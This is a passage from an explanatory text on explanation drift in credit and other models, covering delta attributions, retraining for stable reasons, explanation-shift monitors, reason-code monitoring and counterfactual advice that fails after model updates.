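Updating the background data can also change an explanation, which can make it look as if the model has changed. In the same researchers' explanations of a 74-year-old man's predicted risk of dying, his sex counted heavily when they compared him with the general population, but not when they compared him with other older men.

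### One applicant under two scorecards

Suppose the lender refits its scorecard and keeps the pass mark at 150. The applicant's unchanged file now earns 45 points for payment history, 30 for utilisation and 33 for length of history. The total falls from 110 to 108, so the applicant would still be refused.

The people who barely passed under the old scorecard average 66, 52 and 33 points under the new one. But the new scorecard also has its own group of people who barely pass, and they average 70, 50 and 34. The attributions are:

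| Scorecard and reference group | Payment history | Utilisation | Length of history | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old scorecard, old group | −5 | −35 | −2 | −42 |
| New scorecard, old group | −21 | −22 | 0 | −43 |
| New scorecard, new group | −25 | −20 | −1 | −46 |

Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, give the name delta attribution to the new attribution minus the old one:

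$$\Delta\phi_i(x) = \phi_i^{\text{new}}(x) - \phi_i^{\text{old}}(x)$$

Here the deltas are −20 for payment history, +15 for utilisation and +1 for length of history. The middle row of the table splits them into two parts. Changing the scorecard contributes −16, +13 and +2, and changing the group contributes −4, +2 and −1.

The new scorecard caused most of the shift, cutting utilisation's lead over payment history from 30 points to 1, but utilisation was still the top reason. The refreshed reference group then moved the two reasons only 6 points relative to each other, which put payment history on top. A developer would therefore be wrong to attribute the new top reason to either change alone.

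The split also depends on which change comes first. Suppose the new group would have averaged 68, 54 and 32 points under the old scorecard. Changing the group first gives attributions of −8, −34 and −2, so the group now accounts for −3 of payment history's −20, and the scorecard for −17. Averaging the two orders gives −3.5 and −16.5. These are Shapley values again, with the causes of drift, rather than the features, as the players. For all seven causes, the lender would need results for 128 combinations of old and new, so it will probably pick one order and should state which.

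A lender that compares applicants with people who barely pass has to choose that group again when it updates its scorecard, because the scorecard determines who barely passes. Otherwise, its letters might compare applicants with people whom the new scorecard would refuse.

### What the Shapley value guarantees after an update

With a fixed reference group, the deltas have a simple meaning. Let f_A be the old model and f_B the new one, and take the interventional value function, v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_S̄)]. The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so

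$$v_B(S) - v_A(S) = E\bigl[(f_B - f_A)(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] = v_{B-A}(S)$$

The Shapley formula only multiplies such values by fixed weights and adds them up. It follows that

$$\phi_i(f_B) - \phi_i(f_A) = \phi_i(f_B - f_A)$$

The delta attribution is the ordinary Shapley attribution of a third model, which outputs the number of points the update adds to a person's score. The update adds −15, +10 and +3 points on the three features for the applicant, and an average of +1, −3 and +1 for the old reference group. Subtracting the group's averages from the applicant's values gives −16, +13 and +2, as before.

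The equation holds only if both explanations use the same reference, value function and output scale. It fails, for example, if the old explanation is of the log-odds and the new one is of the probability. If only the new model uses a feature, that feature's old interventional attribution is zero, so its delta equals its new attribution.

Adding up the deltas shows what they leave out:

$$\sum_i \Delta\phi_i(x) = \bigl[f_B(x) - f_A(x)\bigr] - E\bigl[f_B(X) - f_A(X)\bigr]$$

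The applicant lost 2 points and the old group lost 1 on average, so the deltas add up to −1, not −2. An update that lowered everyone's score by ten points would give every feature a delta of zero, even for people it pushed below the cut-off. Delta attributions describe changes in how a person compares with the reference, so a lender explaining a changed decision also has to look at the scores.

Linearity also limits how far an attribution can move. Each delta is a weighted average of differences between two outputs of the third model, so it can't be more than twice that model's largest output, ignoring the sign. If the two models never differ by more than 1 point, no attribution can move by more than 2. But this must hold for every profile used in the calculation, including the mixed ones that match no real person. Two models could agree on every real applicant and still have very different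 attributions, like the two models in the previous section, one of which relied only on utilisation and the other only on the card balance.

Another property of the Shapley value sounds like a promise of stability. It is the last of Lundberg and Lee's three conditions, which they call consistency. Monotonicity is a less confusing name, since it has nothing to do with agreement between runs or methods. Suppose that feature i always adds at least as much to the new model's output as to the old one's:

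$$v_B(S \cup \{i\}) - v_B(S) \;\ge\; v_A(S \cup \{i\}) - v_A(S) \quad \text{for every } S$$

Then φᵢ(f_B) ≥ φᵢ(f_A), because the Shapley value averages these increases with weights that are never negative. If none of them falls, the average can't fall either.

In the scorecard with the old group, utilisation's effect goes from −35 to −22 in every order, so its attribution rises, as monotonicity requires. Monotonicity does not limit how far an attribution may rise or guarantee that a feature keeps its rank. If utilisation had stayed at −35 while payment history went from −5 to −40, utilisation would have lost the top place without any change in how the scorecard scores it. In a model with many interactions, a feature's effect will often rise in some combinations and fall in others, and monotonicity then does not apply.

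### How far explanations move when the data change

Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, studied the effect of new data on neural networks. Their theory concerns the plain gradient and a developer who fine-tunes the old network, meaning that training on the new data starts from the old weights. It proceeds in two steps. First, a limited change in the data produces a limited change in the weights θ:

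$$\lVert\theta_2-\theta_1\rVert \le \sqrt{\frac{L\,d(D_1,D_2)}{\gamma}} + C$$

The distance d between the data sets comes from pairing each old record with a new one so that the total distance is as small as possible. L measures how sharply the old model responds to its inputs, and γ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. C is a constant that should be small. Second, the change in weights limits the average change in the gradients:

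$$E\,\lVert\nabla_x f(x;\theta_2)-\nabla_x f(x;\theta_1)\rVert \le K\,\lVert\theta_2-\theta_1\rVert$$

K is the average sensitivity of the gradients to the weights. For a network with one hidden layer, the researchers show that the limit on K is lower when the weights are small and when its activation function (the curve that each unit applies to its input) bends gently.

The proof assumes that each data set leads to a single best set of weights, which is doubtful for neural networks, and the researchers intend the bounds as a guide to what helps rather than as estimates. Their experiments suggest the same caution. They used World Health Organization data to predict whether a country's life expectancy is above the global median, and compared a network trained on the years before 2012 with one trained on all years:

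| Weight decay | Change in weights, fine-tuned | Change in gradients, fine-tuned | Change in gradients, retrained from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.69 | 0.201 | 0.295 |
| 0.001 | 1.53 | 0.122 | 0.150 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.010 | 0.003 |

From the second row to the third, the theory's main term shrinks by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of 10. The changes Meyer and colleagues measured also shrank, as the theory predicts, but by a factor of 1.6 for the weights and 12 for the gradients.

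Weight decay could reduce these numbers simply by making a network's output flatter. A flatter model has smaller gradients, so the differences between them shrink as well. In the extreme, a model that gives everyone the same score has perfectly stable explanations. Flattening can't explain the whole effect, though, because on a data set of home equity loans weight decay also made the lists of top features more stable, and those lists don't depend on the scale of the gradients. Replacing the usual activation function with a smoother one also helped. On the life expectancy data, it roughly halved the change in gradients after retraining, from 0.150 to 0.076.

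The results for top features are probably the most relevant to refusal notices. The researchers retrained networks from the same starting weights, so differences in initialization did not affect the results. For life expectancy, the new data were the extra years, and for the home equity loans, they were copies of the records with a little random noise. "Shared" below is the average share of the top five features that appeared in both lists with the same sign, and "identical" is the share of cases in which all five matched this way.

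| Explanation method | Loans, shared | Loans, identical | Life expectancy, shared | Life expectancy, identical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | 55% | 1% | 61% | 3% |
| LIME | 66% | 7% | 59% | 6% |
| KernelSHAP | 70% | 9% | 61% | 5% |
| SmoothGrad | 94% | 90% | 94% | 90% |

With KernelSHAP, fewer than one in ten loan applicants kept the same top five features with the same signs after a change that amounted to slightly blurring the records. The features mostly changed places rather than signs, and in 79 percent of the loan cases every feature in either top five kept its sign. Some of the change for LIME and KernelSHAP may be sampling noise, which would appear even without retraining. Agreement was much higher on a third data set, of census incomes, but that model had only six inputs, so any two lists of five must share at least four features.

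SmoothGrad is the clear winner on stability, but it measures slopes, which are not what a refusal notice has to explain.

 

Higher learning rates, smaller batches and longer training also left the old and new networks less alike. Meyer and colleagues advise developers to use the smoothest activation function and the strongest weight decay that don't hurt accuracy, and to fine-tune rather than retrain from scratch. The evidence for fine-tuning is limited. At a weight decay of 0.001, fine-tuning moved the weights less than half as far as retraining did (1.53 against 3.50), but it moved the gradients only slightly less, and the researchers trained the two sets of networks for different lengths of time.

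### Training a new model to keep the old reasons

A developer can also make stability part of the training itself. Matsuno (2024), in *Backward Compatibility in Attributive Explanation and Enhanced Model Training Method*, starts with a score called BCX, for backward compatibility in explanations:

$$\text{BCX} = \frac{E\bigl[\text{Agree}(e_{\text{old}}(x),\, e_{\text{new}}(x))\; s(x,y)\bigr]}{E\bigl[s(x,y)\bigr]}$$

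Here e is a model's explanation of case x, "Agree" is a measure such as top-k agreement, and s is 1 if both models predict the outcome y correctly and 0 otherwise. Suppose a lender checks five past borrowers, and both models are right about three of them. If the old and new top-3 lists for those three share 3, 2 and 1 features, BCX is (1 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3, or 0.67. The other two borrowers don't count, because Matsuno sees little value in preserving the explanation of a wrong prediction.

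The retraining method adds a penalty to the usual training error:

$$\text{average error} + \lambda \times \text{average disagreement with the old explanations}$$

A larger λ puts more weight on the old reasons. Top-k agreement changes in jumps, so standard training can't optimise it, and Matsuno replaces it with smoother penalties. One grows when a feature from the old top k falls behind a feature from outside it. Another is the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers. These can give very different results. In the scorecards with the old group, utilisation stays the top reason by 1 point, so a penalty on the top reason alone would be zero, while the distance is √(16² + 13² + 2²), or 20.7.

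Matsuno tested this on eight data sets, with old networks trained on 200 cases and new ones on 1,000. Closer agreement with the old explanations usually meant higher error. On the two classification data sets with the most features (123 and 300), the penalty also reduced the error, perhaps because it kept the network from overfitting a small sample. On one data set, with the penalty weight λ set too high, at 100, the new model was often worse than the old one.

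BCX requires the true outcome, which is unknown for refused credit applicants, so the score mostly leaves out the people who receive the notices. It also treats a correct prediction as a sign that the explanation is worth keeping. A developer who used this penalty to retrain the classifier that recognised posts about atheism by their headers would therefore reward the new version for relying on the same headers.

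Suzuki (2026), in *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm*, applies the idea to decision trees, which explain a prediction by a rule such as "utilisation above 60 percent and more than two late payments". Two of Suzuki's measures compare only which features appear in the old and new rules, and two others compare the limits. If the limit for utilisation moves from 60 to 62 percent, the first two measures show no change, although someone at 61 percent no longer meets the rule. On ten data sets, penalizing changes in the limits worked better. It also kept the lists of features similar and generally made the new tree more likely to be right on cases the old tree had got right. Training took at most about twice as long.

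### Auditing an update

Hemmat and Fatemi looked for updates that deserve closer inspection, without changing the models. They compared 45 pairs of models from five families on three small data sets. Each feature's score came from occlusion, which means replacing the feature's value with an average and recording how far the model's output falls. They used the same averages and explained the same class for both models in a pair. Their main measures were the overlap between the old and new models' top ten features and a coupling score, which is the correlation across cases between the total size of the changes in feature scores and the size of the change in output.

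Five pairs had a perfect overlap and no unexplained changes in output. These appear to be comparisons of a model with itself, though Hemmat and Fatemi present them as cosmetic updates. Three changed only the search routine that finds a case's nearest neighbours. One switched between two settings of a support vector machine that have the same value once the data are standardised, and one switched between two rules for random forests that both pick three features at a time when there are thirteen. These pairs confirm that the software works, but they don't show that small updates leave explanations unchanged.

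The highlighted coupling score of 0.998 is the best of the 45. Family averages ranged from 0.17 for gradient boosting to 0.81 for random forests. Forests also had the largest deltas, but the study measured them in log-odds, which become extreme when nearly all the trees agree, so the families aren't really comparable.

As a rule of thumb, the researchers would investigate an update with large deltas and a coupling below 0.2, since the reasons have changed without a matching change in output. This rule seems sensible because such an update is easy to miss in accuracy figures and can leave an applicant refused as before but for new reasons.

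### Drift during training

Explanations also move while a model is still learning, and some researchers use this to decide when to stop. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, fine-tuned two small language models for five rounds on two tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether a sentence answers a question. After each round, the study divided the credit for each of 500 fixed examples among its tokens (words or pieces of words). Drift is 1 minus the rank correlation between one round's credit and the next's, averaged over the examples:

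$$D_t = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P}\Bigl[1 - \rho\bigl(\tilde E_t(x),\, \tilde E_{t-1}(x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

P is the set of examples, and Ẽ_t(x) is the credit after round t. The stabilization point is the first round at which the average of two successive drift values is no higher than the run's median drift.

It came at round 3 in every run because of how it is defined. Five rounds give four drift values, D₂ to D₅. If these fall steadily, their median is (D₃ + D₄)/2, which is also the two-round average at round 3, while the average at round 2 is higher. The result is therefore round 3 whether the explanations have almost stopped changing or are still changing a lot.

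In a second, more informative experiment, Dhayalkar put a marker word that gave away the answer in front of 80 percent of the training examples but none of the validation examples. The marker's share of the credit peaked near round 3, when the explanations had supposedly settled. Validation accuracy stayed fairly high, though one model peaked at 84.6 percent, compared with 88.9 percent when trained without the markers. A developer without a clean version for comparison might not have noticed the drop.

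How much drift there is also depends on who measures it and how. In a position paper from July 2026, Elangovan and Ting (2026), *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared heat maps for chest X-rays at two stages of training, before and after fine-tuning the whole network. They kept only the 2,430 images that all three of their networks classified correctly at both stages, so corrected mistakes can't explain the changes. The figures are the area that both maps highlighted, divided by the area that either did:

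| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network under LayerCAM, while DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. For InceptionV3's COVID-19 images, the overlap was 0.720 with LayerCAM and only 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. The paper calls this change in ranking a complete reversal, which is an overstatement because ResNet50V2 comes last under both methods. Still, it is reasonable to expect anyone who claims that a model's explanations are stable to name the explanation method, and to use more than one method to support a general claim.

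### When the reasons should change

Suppose the lender discovers that a card company reported the wrong credit limits for years, making many of the utilisation figures in the lender's training data false. The lender corrects the figures and retrains, and the new model relies less on utilisation. Letters that still cited utilisation first would be consistent with earlier letters but would misdescribe how the new model decides.

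It matters why explanations stay stable after an update. Weight decay and Matsuno's penalty change the model itself, so accurate explanations of the old and new models can be similar because the models are similar. Switching to a smoother explanation method leaves the models as different as before and makes the difference harder to see. But Matsuno's penalty acts only on the attributions, not on the model's behaviour as a whole. Very different models can share an attribution, so a flexible network might satisfy the penalty without keeping the old reasoning. Nobody seems to have checked whether this happens.

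Drift caused by random seeds is the easiest to criticize, because the applicant's reasons change without any new information. If several new models are equally accurate, choosing the one whose reasons are closest to the old model's has little downside. Drift caused by better data or corrected labels should be allowed. Matsuno accepts that it may be unreasonable to match a model from before a severe change in the population. Suzuki leaves open which cases should keep their explanations when the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, and whether the added stability helps anyone in practice.

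### Update opacity

Hatherley considers how updates affect the people who work with a model. A doctor enters a patient's details and gets one diagnosis. After an update, the doctor enters the same details for a similar patient and gets a different one. The newer diagnosis isn't necessarily better, and the doctor can't tell whether it is. Hatherley cites experiments by Bansal and others in which updates disrupted people's sense of when to trust a system, and the joint performance of the people and the system fell until the people adjusted.

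Hatherley calls this update opacity. Under the formal definition, it occurs when experts can't explain why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. This doesn't cover the applicant with 108 points if the output is the decision, since both scorecards refuse the loan. A looser description in the same paper, which includes changes in a system's "reasoning or behaviour", does cover the case.

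Subtracting one version's explanation from the next version's describes the update, provided both use the same method and reference. Hatherley therefore goes a little too far in arguing that ordinary explanations can't help because each describes a single version. The difference is close to what Hatherley calls a bi-factual explanation, which answers why one thing happened in one situation and something else in another. Hatherley worries that such explanations would only approximate the real change in reasoning and might overload people who already have too much to read. The differences are exact for a scorecard. They can also be exact about a neural network's scores, but may not reveal why training produced the change or whether the new reasons are better.

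Developers could also issue "update cards" that list changes in accuracy, training data and known biases. Hatherley doubts that these would be feasible for a model that changes every other day, or specific enough to help with a single patient.

One objection is that people change their minds too, and medical guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. Hatherley replies that a human expert can answer questions about the change, that small updates can alter a model's behaviour dramatically, and that a model may affect millions of decisions at once. The last reply is the strongest, while the first is weaker than it seems because an expert's answer may be a justification rather than the actual reason.

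## Explanations that move while the model stays fixed

Suppose the lender does not change its scorecard, reference group or explanation software for a year. Anyone whose file stays the same will get the same reasons in December as in January, whereas an update to any of the three could change them. The mix of reasons across all the letters may still change, because different people apply. For example, if the lender advertises to students, more of its letters will list a short credit history.

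*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2025) defines what it means for explanations to change while the model stays fixed. Let S(f, x) be the list of attributions for case x under model f. Explanation shift occurs if these lists have a different distribution for new cases than for the training data. Two of the researchers work at the German credit bureau Schufa. Explanation shift interests lenders because they can compute attributions on the day people apply, but can't measure a model's accuracy on new borrowers until they know who has repaid, which can take years.

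### A classifier that tells old explanations from new

Mougan and colleagues detect explanation shift with a second model:

1. Take some cases from the old population that the developers kept out of training, and a batch of new cases.
2. Compute the attributions for every case, with the same method and reference.
3. Label the old cases 0 and the new ones 1, and train a classifier, the detector, to predict the label from the attributions alone.
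4. Test the detector on cases it has not been trained on, and read its AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that it gives a random new case a higher score than a random old one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.
5. If the AUC is clearly above 0.5, inspect which attributions the detector relies on.

The same procedure works on the inputs or the predictions, which makes the three kinds of monitor easy to compare.

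### An example with three inputs

Suppose the model f = x₁ + x₂ also receives a third input, x₃, but ignores it. In the old population, the inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the true outcome is x₁ + x₂ plus noise. With the old population as the reference, the interventional Shapley values are x₁, x₂ and 0.

If old and new cases differ only in their means, and the means are δ standard deviations apart, the best possible detector has

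$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Now let the mean of x₁ rise by 1 and the mean of x₂ fall by 1. The two changes cancel in the sum, so the predictions still have mean 0 and variance 2, and nobody could detect anything from them. The first attribution has moved up by 1 and the second down by 1, so δ = √2 and the AUC is Φ(1), or 0.84. A logistic regression used as the detector would give the two attributions weights of about +1 and −1, which correctly identifies what moved and in which direction. For a lender, this could mean applicants with better payment records and worse card utilisation, whose scores look the same as before.

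The table adds two other changes:

| Change | AUC on inputs | AUC on predictions | AUC on attributions | Model's mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of x₁ up by 1, mean of x₂ down by 1 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.84 | Unchanged |
| Mean of x₃ up by 1 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Unchanged |
| Outcome becomes 2x₁ plus noise | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Up by 2 |

In the second row, an input monitor raises an alarm over x₃, which has no effect on anyone's score, but the attributions don't change. They could change if x₃ were correlated with x₁ or x₂ and the Shapley values were defined by the conditional rule, as Mougan and colleagues define them. Here, as in their example, the unused input is independent of the others.

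The third row is a concept shift, a change in the link between inputs and true outcomes. It is the only row in which the model gets worse, and none of the three monitors detects it. If a rise in interest rates made high card balances riskier, the lender could receive the same kinds of files and send the same letters while more of its borrowers defaulted. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They could detect such a change if they had recorded outcomes, by training a second model on the new outcomes and comparing the two models' attributions. But a lender that had the outcomes could simply check the first model's accuracy.

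The AUC also doesn't measure how much a shift matters to the scores. Suppose the model had a fourth input with a weight of 0.001, and that input's mean rose by 1. Its attributions would be tiny, but a classifier can rescale them, so the AUC would be 0.76, the same as if the weight were 1. A lender that gets an alarm should therefore check how many points the attributions moved.

### Results against other monitors

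Mougan and colleagues simulated an outcome of x₁x₂ + x₃ and trained XGBoost on data in which x₁ and x₂ were uncorrelated. They then raised the correlation in the new data step by step, which leaves the distribution of each single input as it was. In a second test, they used census data to predict income and gradually mixed in people from a racial group that was missing from the training data. The table gives the correlation between each monitor's reading and the true size of the shift:

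| Monitor | Simulated data | Census, XGBoost | Census, logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier on attributions | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Distance between prediction distributions | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Classifier on predictions | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Statistical test on each input | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Classifier on inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Order of feature importance | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.37 |

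The simulated result can be derived for a model that has learned the formula exactly. The interventional attributions of x₁ and x₂ are both x₁x₂/2, so a correlation of ρ raises their averages from 0 to ρ/2. The average prediction also rises, from 0 to ρ, but the attributions are somewhat more sensitive because x₃ adds noise to the prediction, while in the explanation it has a separate attribution. The low figure for the classifier on inputs is probably due to the use of logistic regression, which can't detect a change in correlation when the averages stay the same. A tree-based classifier should do better.

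On the census data, a simple test on each input did as well as the attributions. Attributions are therefore not always better, and the case for monitoring them is that they did well in both settings and can identify the inputs responsible. The correlations measure only whether a monitor's reading grows with the shift, not how often the monitor raises a false alarm.

The experiments on US states show that the alarm depends on the model as well as the population. The researchers trained models on Californian data from 2014 and applied them to several states and Puerto Rico in 2018. For a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, Puerto Rico had the largest explanation shift, mainly because of place of birth. For a model that predicted commutes of more than 20 minutes, Kansas had the largest shift. California in 2018 was the closest to the original data in both cases. In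 another test, very shallow decision trees showed almost no shift when a new group appeared, presumably because they use so few inputs.

### Whether explanations warn of failure

An earlier abstract of *Explanation Shift* suggested that explanation shift could indicate changes in predictive performance better than monitors of the data's distribution. The 2025 version, however, states that the method cannot predict a loss of performance.

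Explanations can also look stable while a model gets worse. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, added noise to the inputs of fixed models and compared the top features before and after. On one synthetic data set, a random forest's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.85, but its top five features under TreeSHAP stayed in the same order. On the COMPAS data, they added noise to age and race. Among people who did not reoffend, the share wrongly flagged as likely to do so rose from 38 to 70 percent in the protected group and from 10 to 36 percent in the other group. Age was not among the top five features before or after, so an auditor who watched only that list would have had no reason to check age.

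This is strong evidence against monitoring lists of top features, but weaker evidence against monitoring attributions in general, because Zafar and colleagues averaged the attributions over everyone and kept only the top features. Mougan and colleagues had already pointed out that if every input moves by the same amount, the order of importance can stay the same although the distribution of attributions has clearly changed. Zafar and colleagues propose running several monitors together and auditing the model if any of them raises an alarm. Their system raised an alarm in every test, including some in which accuracy barely changed. Every test involved some drift, so the system's false alarm rate is unknown, and they acknowledge the risk of false alarms.

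Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, measured whether explanations move early enough to warn that a model is about to fail. Their models classified graphs, such as networks of transactions between accounts. Each model produced sets of predictions meant to contain the true answer 90 percent of the time, and they defined failure as the point when the sets stopped doing so. They expected a warning only if a model could recognise a case from either of two patterns. When the first pattern fades, the attributions move to the second while the predictions remain correct, and the model fails only when the second fades too.

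The results mostly fit. When the researchers gradually removed the nodes that formed the first pattern, their main measure of drift in the explanations raised an alarm a median of 13 steps before failure (each step was a batch of 64 graphs). For models with a good backup, the warning came 29 steps before failure. When both patterns collapsed at once, there was no useful warning. In one of the four gradual scenarios, the alarm came 14 steps too late, although a second measure, which the researchers added afterwards, gave a warning in time. The main measure also missed a change in the density of background connections, which led to failure in all 30 runs. The second measure detected that change, so the researchers report the two separately.

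### Explanations that become less faithful

All these monitors rely on the attributions being equally accurate for old and new cases. If the explanation software describes the model less accurately on unfamiliar inputs, the attributions may change even though the model uses its inputs much as before.

Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of this on text in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*. They trained BERT, then a widely used language model, on six collections of news stories, factual claims and reviews, and tested it on texts from the training period and two later periods. The news model, for example, learned from articles from 2004 to 2006, and the later tests used articles from 2007 and early 2008. They measured sufficiency and comprehensiveness for eight attribution methods and divided each score by the score for randomly chosen words.

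Zhao and colleagues expected faithfulness to fall along with accuracy. Accuracy declined over time on three of the collections, but sufficiency, a measure of faithfulness, followed it in only 5 of the 24 combinations of method and collection. The most dependable method multiplied the model's attention weights by their gradients, and on restaurant and business reviews it scored more than twice as well as random words in every period. LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP generally failed to beat random words. Zhao and colleagues concluded that sufficiency is not a trustworthy measure, so the exact ranking of methods deserves little weight. Still, the study suggests that a lender can't infer from stable accuracy that its explanations are still faithful, or from faithful explanations that its accuracy is stable.

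### An index for streams of explanations

The detector compares two batches. Ostrowski, Kaczmarek-Majer and Alonso-Moral, in *Consistency of Explanations in Evolving Supervised Learning Contexts*, proposed an index in 2026 for a whole series of them. "Consistency" here means that the series is predictable over time, even though each batch contains different cases. Let F_t be a number that summarises the explanations in period t, such as the median attribution for utilisation. The index first forecasts each value from the earlier ones:

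$$\hat F_t = (1-\lambda)\hat F_{t-1} + \lambda F_{t-1} + \beta d_{t-1}, \qquad d_t = (1-\mu)d_{t-1} + \mu(F_t - F_{t-1})$$

A larger λ makes the forecast follow the latest value more closely. The term d is a running estimate of the trend, μ sets how fast it updates, and β sets how much it counts. The index then divides each forecast error by s, the median distance of the values from their own median, and turns the results into a score between 0 and 1:

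$$r_t = \frac{F_t-\hat F_t}{s}, \qquad \text{TCI} = 1 - \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\frac{r_t^2}{\tau^2+r_t^2}$$

T is the number of periods, and a smaller τ makes the index more sensitive to small errors.

Suppose the median shortfall on utilisation among refused applicants is 20, 21, 20, 30 and 31 points over five months. With λ = 1 and β = 0, each forecast is the previous month's value, so the errors are 1, −1, 10 and 1, and s is 1. With τ = 2, the four penalties are 0.20, 0.20, 0.96 and 0.20, and the index is 0.61. The fourth month accounts for most of the loss, so the monthly penalties show when the jump occurred.

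But a series of 20.0, 20.1, 20.0, 21.0 and 21.1 would also score 0.61, because dividing by s removes the scale. A lender would have to look at the points themselves to tell a serious change from a trivial one. It would also have to recompute old scores as it added new months, since s depends on the whole series.

Ostrowski and colleagues tested the index on simulated data with recurring disturbances, all of which had appeared in the models' training data. The models' AUC stayed between 0.93 and 1.00, but the attributions for one class jumped repeatedly, and the index flagged those periods. The researchers present the index as a complement to accuracy and do not claim that it identifies causes. In this experiment, the jumps were mostly harmless because the models could handle the changes in the data.

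### Monitoring reason codes

Lenders already produce a simple stream of explanations in the letters they send. According to FinRegLab, some banks review the distribution of reason codes over time, since a shift may mean applicants have changed. They do this separately from their checks on whether the reasons are accurate.

Banks have traditionally monitored the inputs instead, with a measure called the population stability index (PSI). If e_i is the old share of cases in category i and a_i is the new share, then

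$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

FinRegLab warns that in a model with hundreds or thousands of variables, this can lead to many investigations of changes that barely affect the predictions. Some banks therefore give more weight to the most predictive variables, or add monitors that examine several variables together. Reason codes filter out some of these minor changes automatically, because letters list only large contributions.

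The same formula works for reason codes. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people in a month, and the top reason is utilisation for 600 of them, payment history for 300 and length of history for 100. The next month it refuses 1,000 similar applicants for the same reasons, plus 500 students whose top reason is length of history. The shares change from 60, 30 and 10 percent to 40, 20 and 40 percent, which gives a PSI of 0.54. Utilisation's share has fallen by a third even though the lender refused as many people for it as before, so the lender needs the counts as well as the shares to see what happened.

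Two checks can narrow down the cause of an alarm like this. The lender can first run a sample of old files through the current system. If those files now get different reasons, something in the system has changed, such as the list that assigns features to phrases. If the reasons are the same, the lender can check whether attributions have changed across all applicants, including those it approved. If they haven't, the likely cause is a new cut-off or policy rule, which changes who gets a letter. Otherwise, either the applicants or the data about them have changed. A credit bureau that began recording missing card limits as zero could produce the same pattern as a real rise in borrowing, and the lender would have to inspect the files to tell the two apart.

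Reason codes also miss changes in the size of a shortfall. If utilisation is already everyone's top reason and the typical shortfall grows from 35 to 45 points, the letters stay the same. The codes cover only refused applicants, so they don't show whether approved borrowers are still repaying as the model predicted.

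## Advice that stops working when the model changes

Many refused applicants will take a counterfactual explanation as advice on how to get the loan. If the lender replaces its model before they apply again, the advice may no longer work. An update can also change the reasons in an attribution, but someone who followed a counterfactual has already spent money or effort on it.

### The cheapest change that works

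Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, write the usual search for a counterfactual x′ as

$$x' = \arg\min_{x' \in \mathcal{A}} c(x, x') \quad \text{such that } f(x') = 1$$

Here x is the applicant's file, f(x′) = 1 means that the model approves, and 𝒜 is the set of profiles the person could reach, which rules out a change of race, for example. The cost c stands for effort. It is often just the sum of the changes in all the features, after rescaling them to comparable units. Most software solves an easier version:

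$$x' = \arg\min_{x' \in \mathcal{A}} \; \ell\bigl(f(x'), 1\bigr) + \lambda\, c(x, x')$$

The loss ℓ is large when the model is far from approving, and λ sets the weight given to effort relative to the loss. The software starts from the applicant's file and changes it in small steps that reduce the total.

The smallest change that gets a loan approved puts the applicant on the boundary between refusal and approval, at least when features can take any value. If it put them well inside the approval region, they could change slightly less and still get the loan. Because they are on the boundary, any model update that lowers their score leads to a refusal. If an update is as likely to lower the score as to raise it, the advice has about an even chance of still working.

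The applicant with 110 points hears that 40 more points on utilisation would be enough. They pay down their cards, which raises their utilisation points from 20 to 60 and their total to 150 under the old scorecard. But the lender now uses the new scorecard, which gave the original file 108 points. The same improvement earns 30 points under the new scorecard, so the total is 138 and the lender refuses again.

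Aiming for more utilisation points would not have been enough for this applicant. If each old utilisation point is worth three quarters of a new one, closing the 42-point gap takes 42/0.75 = 56 old points. The old scorecard gave at most 70 points for utilisation, so the applicant had only 50 left to gain. They would also have had to improve their payment history, which the advice didn't mention.

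### Early measurements

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, were among the first to measure how often this happens. They trained a model on one data set, computed counterfactuals for the people it refused, trained the same type of model on a second data set, and counted how many of the counterfactuals the new model refused. These are the results for the search method that Wachter and colleagues proposed:

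| Model | Bail cases, 1978 then 1980 | Students, Jordan then Kuwait | German Credit, then a corrected version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 98% | 66% | 4% |
| Random forest | 1% | 76% | 37% |
| XGBoost | 0.5% | 57% | 24% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Larger neural network | 0.1% | 30% | 0% |

The failure rates are erratic, and no type of model did well on all three. The student data sets had fewer than 130 records each, so individual figures from them mean little. Bad retraining does not explain the failures, since the logistic regression's accuracy on the bail data rose from 94 to 95.4 percent while nearly all of its advice stopped working.

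Rawal and colleagues also derive a formula for a simple case. Suppose counterfactuals overshoot the boundary by random distances that follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1/ρ, and the boundary then moves a distance δ against the applicants. The advice fails for everyone who overshot by less than δ:

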